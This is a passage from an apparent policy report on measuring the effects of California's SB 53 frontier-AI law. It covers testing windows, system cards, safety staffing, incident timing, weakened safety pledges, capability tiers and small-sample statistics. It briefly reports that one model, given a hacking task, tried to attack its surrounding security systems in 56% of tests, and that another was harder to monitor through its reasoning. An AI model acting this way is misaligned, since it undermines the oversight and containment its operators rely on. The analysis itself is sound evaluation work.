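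The evaluator should record the exact dates of each outside tester's access and what that access allowed. Google DeepMind gave testers access with the safety filters switched off. xAI provided a version with no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. Testers may learn more from 10 days with such a version than from 20 days with the public one.

The definition of the window also has to specify which model version starts it. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 (snapshots taken during development) as well as the final release candidates. If the window starts with the first checkpoint, a company can lengthen it by sharing an early version that differs from the product. It is better to start the window when testers receive a release candidate and to record earlier access separately.

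Public release is not always the right end point either. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 that outsiders finished testing the model only after its own staff were widely using it, and the 2026 index reports a similar answer. A company could give testers 25 days before public release and still expose its own systems to an untested model during that time.

In an invented example with three companies, A gives testers 8 business days, B gives 12 and C gives 20 before a law. After the law, A gives 22, B gives 21 and C gives 25.

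| Company (invented) | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 22 | +14 |
| B | 12 | 21 | +9 |
| C | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Median | 12 | 22 | +9 |

The median window rises by 10 days, from 12 to 22. But the median of the three companies' changes is 9 days, because the median company is B before the law and A after it. Both figures are correct, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the data. The number of companies that reach the Code's 20 days is also worth reporting. It rises from one to all three.

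The 10-day increase is a before-and-after difference, so it still includes drift. In this example, the windows after the law are all slightly above 20 days, which suggests that the companies were aiming at the figure in the European Code. SB 53 sets no minimum window, so if it were the law being evaluated, much of the increase could be due to the Code.

### System cards

For each release, the evaluator should record the release date, the date the system card was published and what the card contained when it was first published. A yes-or-no entry for "published a system card" would not distinguish a full report on release day from a short summary three months later.

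Measuring a card's contents requires a fixed checklist, with items such as whether the card gives the results of risk tests, names the outside evaluators and describes the released version. Wan and colleagues provide a partial baseline. They found in 2025 that only 4 of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. The four included OpenAI and Anthropic.

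An evaluator should check the model card itself instead of relying on the company's description of it. In the 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version that went through their final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the answer that it had modified the model further and had described all the changes in its documentation. It disclosed only in an added comment that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention some very minor changes. It said it gives more detail in fuller reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

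### Safety staff and reporting lines

A staffing indicator should give the number of full-time technical employees who work mainly on safety, counted on the same day each year, as a share of all technical employees. The share matters because these companies grow quickly. A hypothetical company that goes from 50 safety employees among 500 technical staff to 80 among 1,600 has added 30 safety employees, but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%.

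Public figures on safety staffing are scarce. The institute's survey asked companies how many technical staff each safety team had, counting each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai reported "10+" people in a team working on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing safeguards. Even complete numbers could mislead if one company counted such a team and another counted only long-term research. The evaluator should classify people by their tasks, because a company can rename a team without changing anybody's work.

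A reporting line shows who hears about a danger and who can act on it. The evaluator can count the management levels between the head of safety and the board, and record who can stop a release. Developers' published frameworks contain some of this information. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on training and release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them.

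The formal line is only half of the picture. A group with no veto may get its way every time, while an officer with full authority may never use it. It would be more informative to record each occasion on which the safety staff recommended a delay or a condition, and what the leaders then did. If they followed 9 of 10 such recommendations in 2025 and 4 of 10 in 2028, something important has changed even if the organisation chart has not. (These numbers are invented.)

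Outsiders can seldom see either kind of information. Among the companies in the 2025 transparency index, only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organisation chart for the teams behind their main model. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three internal councils, but a later version replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". The new wording does not show whether the councils still do the same work. To measure staffing and reporting lines under SB 53, the legislature's evaluator will probably have to ask companies for dated internal records.

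### Time to detect and report incidents

Each incident has three important dates: when it happened, when the company discovered it and when the company reported it. The time from incident to discovery measures how well the company monitors its systems, and the time from discovery to report measures how promptly it informs the authorities.

OpenAI's incident involving Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, shows why the evaluator needs all three dates. The access occurred on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Without the exact day of discovery, the evaluator can only say that detection took between 44 and 74 days and reporting took between 10 and 40.

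The exact day in August when OpenAI made the discovery would matter if a 15-day reporting limit like California's applied to the incident. OpenAI would have met such a limit only if it made the discovery on or after 26 August. The incident may not have been serious enough to count under SB 53. Whether a developer meets a reporting deadline also doesn't show how long the discovery took, and the weeks before discovery were the longer part of the delay here.

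Average detection times can also improve even when companies are not detecting incidents any faster. An evaluator who stops collecting data in December 2028 will know about a November incident only if the company found it within weeks. November incidents that take half a year to discover will be missing from the data, which lowers the average. One remedy is to give every incident the same follow-up period. For example, the evaluator could compare only incidents discovered within 90 days and leave out any that happened in the last 90 days of the study.

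Real incidents may be too few for a reliable average. Emergency drills can supply more data, because the organiser knows exactly when the simulated incident began. The Future of Life Institute already asks companies in its survey whether they have held a live drill in the past year. An evaluator could also ask how long the staff took to notice the problem and restrict the model.

### How quickly commitments change

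The case for measuring companies depends partly on the premise that they change more slowly than their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan made this argument about regulation, and it matters equally for evaluation. Recent changes to safety frameworks test that premise.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and the final version in August. In the draft it promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and said it would notify the police immediately in certain cases. In the final version the promise of outside testing was gone, and xAI wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It had said that it would update its safety arguments after further testing, and now said that it might do so if necessary. It also loosened several of its capability thresholds, which affects comparisons between tiers.

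The most important changes concern pause pledges, which are promises to stop developing or releasing a model if it comes too close to a danger threshold before adequate safeguards are ready. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. Expert graders for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges. OpenAI, for instance, had reserved the option to adjust its requirements depending on how competitors behave.

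The experts were highly critical, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They worried that if each company ties its safeguards to those of its rivals, all of them can lower their standards together. However, Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which notes that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also point out that Anthropic explained its reasons publicly and at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind when they made their earlier changes.

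Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated May 2025, lasted about nine months. It outlived several model versions, as the company's leading Opus model went from version 4 to 4.6 in that time, but it lasted only about a quarter of the three years that the SB 53 evaluation is meant to cover. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a commitment recorded in 2025 will still hold in 2028.

Practices may be more stable than the documents that describe them. A company can weaken a promise and go on testing as before, or keep the promise and test less. There is little public evidence on how fast conduct changes, which is another reason to collect dated events. The kinds of activity do seem stable, since the leading companies continue to publish frameworks, test models before release and revise their policies. The evaluator can rely on finding these activities in both years, but has to measure their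 content each time.

For every revision, the evaluator should record the old wording, the new wording, the date and any reason the company gave. It also helps to note whether a model was close to a threshold at the time. For example, Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework in tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the final framework a month later no longer contained them. The timing gives the evaluator reason to ask why xAI removed the thresholds, though it does not prove that Grok 4 was the cause.

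Dates also help evaluators judge what SB 53 caused. xAI loosened its wording before the law took effect, and Anthropic dropped its pledge afterwards. The trend had therefore begun before the law took effect, but an evaluator who looked only at Anthropic might miss this and blame the law.

An overall score can hide a change as large as a developer dropping its pause pledge. SaferAI uses 65 criteria, so each one carries about 1.5% of the total weight on average. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its safety framework in the 2026 index, a B-, after it had dropped its pledge. The evaluator should report the few most important commitments separately, such as pausing and outside testing.

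### Missing data

In its 2025 table on outside testing, the Future of Life Institute entered "not mentioned" for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies may have let outsiders test their models without disclosing it, so the entry does not mean zero. If the evaluator enters zero days for 2025 and a company then discloses a 15-day testing window in 2028, the data will show a 15-day improvement that may never have happened.

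A company's grade can also fall because it stops answering. xAI completed the institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade fell from D to F. The experts had other reasons for the low grade, including reports that people had used xAI's chatbot to make sexual images of minors. But they also had less information about xAI's testing than the year before, so the missing survey response may explain part of the fall.

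One way to handle a missing value is to calculate the result for the lowest and highest values it could have. If the invented example of testing windows also included a company D that disclosed nothing in either year, the median would be between 10 and 16 days before the law and between 21.5 and 23.5 days after it. The increase could therefore be as small as 5.5 days or as large as 13.5. The median window still became longer whatever D's windows were, but the increase may not have been 10 days.

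### Scorers who disagree

Two people from the Stanford team scored every indicator for every company independently, and they agreed in 89.4% of cases. That sounds impressive, but some agreement happens by chance. The initial scores averaged about 31 points out of 100. Two people who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time:

0.31 × 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.57

The scorers achieved about three quarters of the agreement possible beyond chance, since (0.894 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) is roughly 0.75. This is good, but they still disagreed enough to matter when a company's score changes by only a few points.

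Such a check is harder for the other two projects. At SaferAI, reviewers discussed the first researcher's scores until few disagreements remained, so the final scores do not show how much two independent readers would have differed. The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. An evaluator of SB 53 should have at least two people score a sample of the documents separately, and publish how often they agreed before discussing their differences.

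SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores. This lets a critic challenge a particular judgment, which is often more useful than an agreement rate. How much a disagreement between raters matters depends on what the evaluator reports. If one rater gives a criterion 25% and another gives it 50%, SaferAI's overall score will typically change by less than half a point. But if the evaluator reports that criterion by itself, the second rater's result is twice the first's.

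### Companies that write to the rubric

Companies can raise their scores by writing what the scorers are looking for. The Stanford team sends each company its initial score and invites a response. In 2025, companies clarified or added information on an average of 18.9 indicators, which raised their final scores by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The index is meant to encourage this kind of disclosure, but the scores would have risen without any legislation, so the increase is a source of drift for someone evaluating a law.

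The AI Safety Index may have a similar influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. If a company improves its whistleblowing policy in 2027, the evaluator will have to consider whether SB 53 or the index prompted the change.

Laws can have the same effect as rubrics. A score that counts how many of SB 53's ten required subjects a framework mentions will rise to ten through compliance alone. Evaluators would learn more by scoring how specific each passage is and then looking for a dated event that shows the company acting on it. A promise of outside testing should lead to a contract with a tester, and a promise of yearly audits should lead to an auditor's report. Evaluators could also keep some criteria private until the scoring is finished, so that companies cannot prepare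 for them. Determining whether companies with high scores produce safer models requires separate evidence about the models themselves.

### What California's incident summaries will add

By the end of 2028, the evaluator can expect two of California's yearly incident summaries, in January 2027 and January 2028. Unlike the three scoring projects, they will provide an official count based on reports that companies were legally required to make.

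An evaluator can use the counts to check other sources. If journalists have described six incidents that seem to meet the law's definition and the state's summary contains two, either the companies are failing to report or the definition is narrower than it looks. But there is no official count for 2025, so the summaries cannot support a before-and-after comparison. They are also anonymous, so an evaluator cannot use them to connect a company's incidents with its testing windows or staffing.

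The number of reports may also rise because a company has improved its monitoring and is finding incidents it would previously have missed, even if its models are behaving better. To check for this, the evaluator needs to know when each incident happened and when the company discovered it. If reports increase while the time between those dates gets shorter, better monitoring is a plausible explanation. The public summaries may not include the dates, so the evaluator should request them along with the underlying reports.

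## Comparing models within capability tiers

The models of 2028 will be far more capable than those of 2025. To find out whether models became safer, an evaluator therefore compares test results from earlier and later models of about the same capability, one tier at a time, and then combines the results across tiers.

### Tiers that developers define

The largest developers already sort their models by dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write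 working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

Other developers define their tiers differently. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help in making known weapons and CB-2 for help in making new ones. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", each marking the point at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a severe risk in one area, such as cyberattacks. CB-2 and Critical are therefore different tiers, and an evaluator cannot pool them.

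Even a single company may place a model in different tiers for different areas. The table gives OpenAI's ratings for four models, taken from its system cards for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex and from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

| Model | Release | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 2025 | Below High | Treated as High | Below High |
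| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical | High | High |

An evaluator of SB 53 who relies on OpenAI's own labels can compare High-tier models in biology from before and after the law took effect, but in cybersecurity can compare only models below High. OpenAI's High tier in biology contained models before then and still does. Its High tier in cybersecurity was empty until GPT-5.3-Codex, released five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the model before it as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High.

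A developer's tier can also be too wide to be useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into practice systems. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, yet both were below OpenAI's High level. OpenAI had dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. Models with such different scores are hardly alike, so the evaluator needs some way to divide the tier.

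### Bands on an outside scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers one way to define capability tiers. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The further a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its predicted score on that benchmark. This lets Epoch place two models on one scale even if they have scores on different benchmarks, provided that enough other models have scores on both. The evaluator can then divide the scale into tiers, such as 140 to 150 and 150 to 160.

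Band width is a compromise. The leading models' scores are so uncertain that many models in a five-point band may belong in the one above or below. Ten-point bands sort models more reliably, but the models in each band differ more from one another.

The index also measures general ability, and two models with the same score may differ in how much they could help somebody make a weapon. An evaluator studying resistance to requests about biological weapons would do better to sort models by their scores on biology tests. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines a tier of this kind in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The tier is based on three models for which the developers had adopted biological safeguards as a precaution: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. METR presumes that any model with similar scores on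 biological benchmarks belongs in the same tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise. All three models date from before SB 53, so an evaluator could use them as a fixed reference point for every company. METR's example tier for cyberattacks is even more exact, since a model enters it when it solves half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

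In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as another scale. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, and lower values mean better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports values, on a logarithmic scale, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. He argues that perplexity will remain informative after today's benchmarks become too easy.

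Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses what a model gains by reasoning step by step. The effect is large. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A tier based on perplexity could include both, even though they are far apart on Epoch's index. Comparing models from different companies is even harder because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief says that developers' scores are not directly comparable. For now, perplexity is more useful as a check within one company than as the main scale for evaluating several.

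### From separate tiers to one result

The evaluator should fix the bands before seeing any safety results. Otherwise, they could draw the lines to make the law look better or worse. If the bands are based on Epoch's index, fixing them includes saving one edition and using it for every model, because Epoch revises its estimates as new test results come in.

Next, the evaluator places every model from both periods in a band. A model close to a boundary can count as half a model in each of the two bands. The test conditions have to match, because safeguards can hide ability. OpenAI therefore measures dangerous abilities on a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings. It also treats each result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. If testers examined a 2025 model with 2025 tools and a 2028 model with better ones, the comparison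 may understate the older model's ability. The evaluator should retest the older model with the newer tools if it is still available.

The evaluator then compares safety outcomes within each band, again under the same conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model assigned a hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI ran both models without its normal cyber safeguards. If only one had run with them, evaluators could have learned very little about either model from the comparison.

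Finally, the evaluator averages the changes across the bands and has to state the weights. This invented example shows why the weights matter. The evaluator runs a safeguard test on ten models before a law and on ten afterwards, and the percentages are failure rates.

| Invented example | Before the law | After the law | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 8 models, 10% | 2 models, 5% | −5 |
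| Higher tier | 2 models, 40% | 8 models, 30% | −10 |
| All ten models | 16% | 25% | +9 |

Both tiers improved, but the overall failure rate rose by 9 percentage points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because higher-tier models fail more often and their share of the total grew from 20% to 80%. To remove the effect of the changing mix, the evaluator takes the change in each tier and weights both periods in the same way:

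old mix: 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −6

new mix: 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−10) = −9

If companies had kept releasing the old mix of models, the failure rate would have fallen from 16% to 10%. With the new mix, it falls from 34% to 25%, where 34% is the rate the new mix would have produced if each tier still failed as often as before. The legislature will be deciding about a market closer to the new mix, so the 9-point fall is probably more useful. The evaluator should still publish the change in each tier so that readers can apply other weights.

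Counting each model once gives a model with a hundred million users the same weight as one that a few laboratories use, even though the first gives attackers more opportunities. Weighting models by use would reflect that difference, but developers seldom publish usage figures by model, so an evaluator may have to ask for them.

The falls of 6 and 9 points still include drift, because the weighting holds only the mix of models constant.

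A growing share of advanced models can also make safeguards appear to improve, because developers protect their most dangerous models more heavily. GPT-6 Astra, in the Critical tier, refused 91.5% of OpenAI's own set of requests designed to get round its cyber safeguards, while GPT-5.6 Sol, in the High tier, refused 59%. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised hacking model, kept within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time in one test, against 94.49% for the older GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical and rated GPT-5.6 Cyber High, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Neither comparison separates the effect of the tier from that of time, since OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026.

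Evaluators also need to choose the outcome measure in advance, because a model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope but harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning. An evaluator who chose between these measures after seeing the results could report whichever trend was more convenient.

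### Changes in the labels

Developers assign tiers to their own models, partly by judgment. At OpenAI, certain scores on automated tests suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. The group bases its conclusion on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so two models with the same test scores could end up in different tiers.

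The grounds for each rating are worth recording along with the rating, because a developer may place a model in a tier without establishing that it has reached the threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, because the company could not rule it out. Yet Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it the first model that "hits" High. An evaluator who recorded only Altman's words would miss the doubt. The grounds can also change. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it.

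Placing models in higher tiers as a precaution can distort comparisons within tiers, even though it is sensible as a safety policy. Suppose a lower tier contains three models that each fail a test 5% of the time and one that fails 25%, for an average of 10%. The higher tier contains two models that each fail 40%. If the developer becomes more cautious and moves the model that fails 25% into the higher tier, the lower tier's average drops to 5% and the higher tier's to 35%. Both tiers appear to have improved by 5 percentage points, although no model's behavior has changed.

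Doctors call this problem stage migration. When better scans reveal cancer spread that would previously have been missed, patients move from an early stage to a late one, and average survival can rise in both stages even though nobody lives longer. SB 53 could have a similar effect, because a company that has to publish its thresholds and explain its assessments may become more willing to place a model in a higher tier when its classification is uncertain. The evaluator can check for this by moving all the models that were placed in a higher tier as a precaution down one tier and recalculating the result. If the improvement disappears, it was caused by the change in classification.

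Developers also revise what the tiers mean, so "High" may not mean the same in 2028 as it did in 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. It removed persuasion and split "model autonomy" into several categories, of which only self-improvement kept formal thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California and EU law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

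OpenAI at least included a list of changes in its 2025 version. Stelling and colleagues found that without such a list and the reasons for each change, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate update from a weaker commitment. They also found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so different people may reach different ratings even when the definition hasn't changed. The safest course is to save the 2025 definitions and have one group of assessors apply them to the models from both periods, without telling the assessors how the developer rated each model.

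### When a law changes a model's tier

Comparing models within tiers assumes that the law affects how safe a model is at a given level of ability, but a law may also affect the ability itself. One precaution in METR's example framework is to filter hazardous biology and chemistry out of the training data so that a model never reaches the dangerous tier.

In a hypothetical case, two models would have landed in a higher biology tier and failed a safeguard test 40% of the time. Because of a law, their developer filters the data, and the models land in the lower tier instead, where they fail 10% of the time like the other models there. The failure rate in each tier stays the same, so comparing models within tiers shows no effect, even though the law has made two models much less dangerous. Publishing the number of models in each tier alongside the failure rates would reveal the shift.

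A general scale such as Epoch's is useful here because removing some biology from the training data should hardly change a model's overall score. The filtered models would stay in the same band, so comparing models within that band would show the improvement.

Delayed releases cause a related difficulty. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. If a law leads companies to withhold their least safe models permanently, the average safety of released models will improve even if no model's safeguards do. That would be a real benefit of the law, but an evaluator who attributed it to stronger safeguards would misinform the legislature. To distinguish the effect of withholding models from the effect of stronger safeguards, the evaluator needs a list of models that companies finished but did not release.

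### Leaders and followers

An evaluator can compare models that reached a capability tier before the law took effect (leaders) with models that reached the same tier afterwards (followers). Gemini 3 Pro, released before SB 53 took effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released after, are one such pair. If followers resist attacks better than leaders did at the same level of capability, the law may be one of the reasons.

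The number of followers will probably grow. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites a projection by Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed SB 53's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She also explains that followers may differ from leaders because a developer can reach high capability at a fraction of the original cost through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. The smaller model takes on much of the larger one's behaviour, perhaps including habits of refusal that its own developer did nothing to create. Because its training may use much less computing power, it can be as capable as the leader and still fall outside the law. The evaluator therefore has to check whether the law covered each follower, and cannot assume it from the release date.

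Followers are also released later than leaders, when both developers and attackers have learned more. Their developers can copy safeguards that the leaders' developers have already worked out and published, which would make followers safer without any law. A follower may also face better attacks than the leader did at its release. If the leader is still available, the evaluator can correct for this by running the same attacks on both models. The comparison will still include the developers' progress, which is a form of drift.

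Some companies' policies also treat followers differently on purpose. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. METR's example framework waives some security requirements for a model that is weaker than one whose weights anybody can already download, presumably because stealing the weaker model would gain a thief little. Under rules like these, a follower may have lighter protection than an equally capable leader, and an evaluator could mistake that for a failure of the law.

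An invented example shows how much the result depends on which later models are compared. Before a law, companies A and B each have a leading model in a band, and both models fail a safeguard test 40% of the time. Afterwards, A releases a cheaper model in the same band that fails 32% of the time, and B no longer has a model in the band. A new company, C, releases one that fails 20% of the time, because C sells only to vetted businesses and refuses most questions about security. The average failure rate falls by 14 points, from 40% to 26%, but the rate for A, the only company with a model in the band in both periods, falls by 8 points. The other 6 points depend on C's choice of customers and on B's absence.

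Where possible, the evaluator should give most weight to pairs from the same company, such as last year's leading model and this year's cheaper one, because the developer's general habits are more likely to be the same for both models. These pairs are still imperfect, since a company may put less effort into protecting a budget product.

### Tiers that were empty before the law

The legislature is likely to care most about the most capable models, but there may be no earlier models to compare them with. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first model OpenAI placed in the Critical tier for cybersecurity, and no OpenAI model from before SB 53 belongs there. Widening the tier to include older models would mean comparing Astra with models that lack the capabilities that make it dangerous. The widened tier would fail a condition called overlap, which also matters when evaluators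 apply old results to new models.

The weights can hide this problem. Suppose the ten models after the law in the earlier invented example consist of two lower-tier models, four higher-tier models and four in a new top tier. The lower tier again improves by 5 points and the higher tier by 10. If the evaluator uses the old mix, the result is still a fall of 6 points. That figure looks complete, but it leaves out the four top-tier models because the old mix gives their tier no weight.

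If the evaluator uses the new mix, the gap becomes visible, because 40% of the weight belongs to a tier with no earlier failure rate. Suppose the top-tier models fail 20% of the time. Had such models existed before the law, their failure rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. The two known tiers lower the average by 5 points. The top tier could raise it by up to 8 points or lower it by up to 32, so the overall change lies between a rise of 3 points and a fall of 37.

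That range is too wide to show whether safeguards improved. The evaluator could narrow it by assuming, for instance, that top-tier models would have failed at least as often as higher-tier ones did before the law. The overall change would then be a fall of at least 13 points. But Astra refused far more attacks than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, so the assumption could easily be wrong. It is more honest to report a fall of about 8 points for the six models in tiers with a baseline, and to state separately that the tier comparison gives no estimate for the other four.

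## Estimating an effect when only a few developers are covered

The main drawback of using companies as the unit of evaluation is that there are so few of them. With only eight, one unusual company can shift the average a long way, and an evaluator has little basis for judging whether a difference is more than chance.

### How many companies SB 53 covers

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 computing operations, which is above SB 53's threshold of 10^26, and it classes the estimate as high-precision. GPT-4, released in 2023, fell short of the threshold by only a factor of about five. These figures contradict a Brookings article which says that no current model meets the threshold and that it is several orders of magnitude above today's training runs. That claim also conflicts with the article's own count of five to eight covered companies, because it would mean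 the law covers hardly any developers.

The evidence on other companies is weaker. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but it calls this speculative and gives a likely range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. It estimates 0.64 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These estimates date from about the middle of 2025. Since Epoch finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year, the leading developers have probably crossed the threshold by now. Few had said so publicly when the law firm WilmerHale published *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025).

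Five to eight covered developers is therefore a reasonable guess for late 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* similarly predicts that the Illinois law, which has the same thresholds, will cover "only a handful" of developers. The names still need checking, because Brookings' examples leave out xAI, which has the best-documented model above the computing threshold. New York may provide a better list. It also uses these thresholds and has told large developers operating in the state to register by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review.

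The number of models will grow faster than the number of companies, since many of the new models will come from the same few developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027, though the number could be as low as 10 or as high as 80, depending partly on how much companies invest.

### Many models from one company

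If eight companies each release six models, an evaluator has 48 system cards to score and 48 sets of safeguards to test. But models from one company share a safety team, a framework and a testing procedure. If the head of safety decides to give outside testers three weeks with every release, the evaluator will record that one decision six times.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-company correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if two models from the same company are no more alike than two from different companies, and 1 if all of a company's models give the same result. The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. For n companies with m models each, it is:

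effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

To see where the formula comes from, let σ² be the variance of a single result. If all nm results were independent, their average would have variance σ²/(nm). But each result is correlated with the m − 1 others from its company, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The formula gives the number of independent results whose average would have this larger variance.

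If 8 companies each have 6 models, and outcomes for models from the same company have a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 48 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 12. An evaluator who treats the 48 models as independent will report a margin of error half as wide as it should be, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

Collecting more models from the same companies barely helps. Going from six to 12 models per company raises the effective sample size only from 12 to 12.6, and no number of models could raise it above 8 / 0.6, or about 13.3. Adding two companies instead, with six models each, would raise it to 15.

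The right value of ρ depends on the outcome. If a company was equally strict in 2025 and 2028, its strictness cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one year from the other, and ρ then depends on how closely the company's models changed together. Eight companies are too few to estimate ρ well, so it is safer to calculate one change for each company, weighting its models by capability tier, and to analyse the eight changes.

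### Comparing covered and uncovered companies

The eight changes still include drift. An evaluator can try to remove it by subtracting the average change at companies the law doesn't cover, a method called difference-in-differences. The result equals the regime effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published safety policies, including smaller developers such as Magic and Cohere. Any that fall below SB 53's thresholds are possible comparison companies.

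The usual formulas for a margin of error fail with groups this small because they estimate each group's variation from its own members. For a group with only one member, that estimate is zero. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment with no effect, comparing one to five treated units with 100 untreated ones. A standard test with an intended false-positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 84% with one treated unit and 15% with five.

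Timothy Conley and Christopher Taber proposed a remedy in 2011. As Alvarez and colleagues explain, their method uses the untreated units to estimate how much results vary by chance, then tests whether the treated units changed by more. It normally needs many untreated units, and it assumes that chance affects both groups equally. SB 53 fits both conditions poorly. There may be very few uncovered developers, and small developers' results will probably vary more because they release fewer models. If a company releases two models in a year, the share that outside testers saw early can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Bruno Ferman and Cristine Pinto later developed a correction for differences in size, but it also relies on many untreated units.

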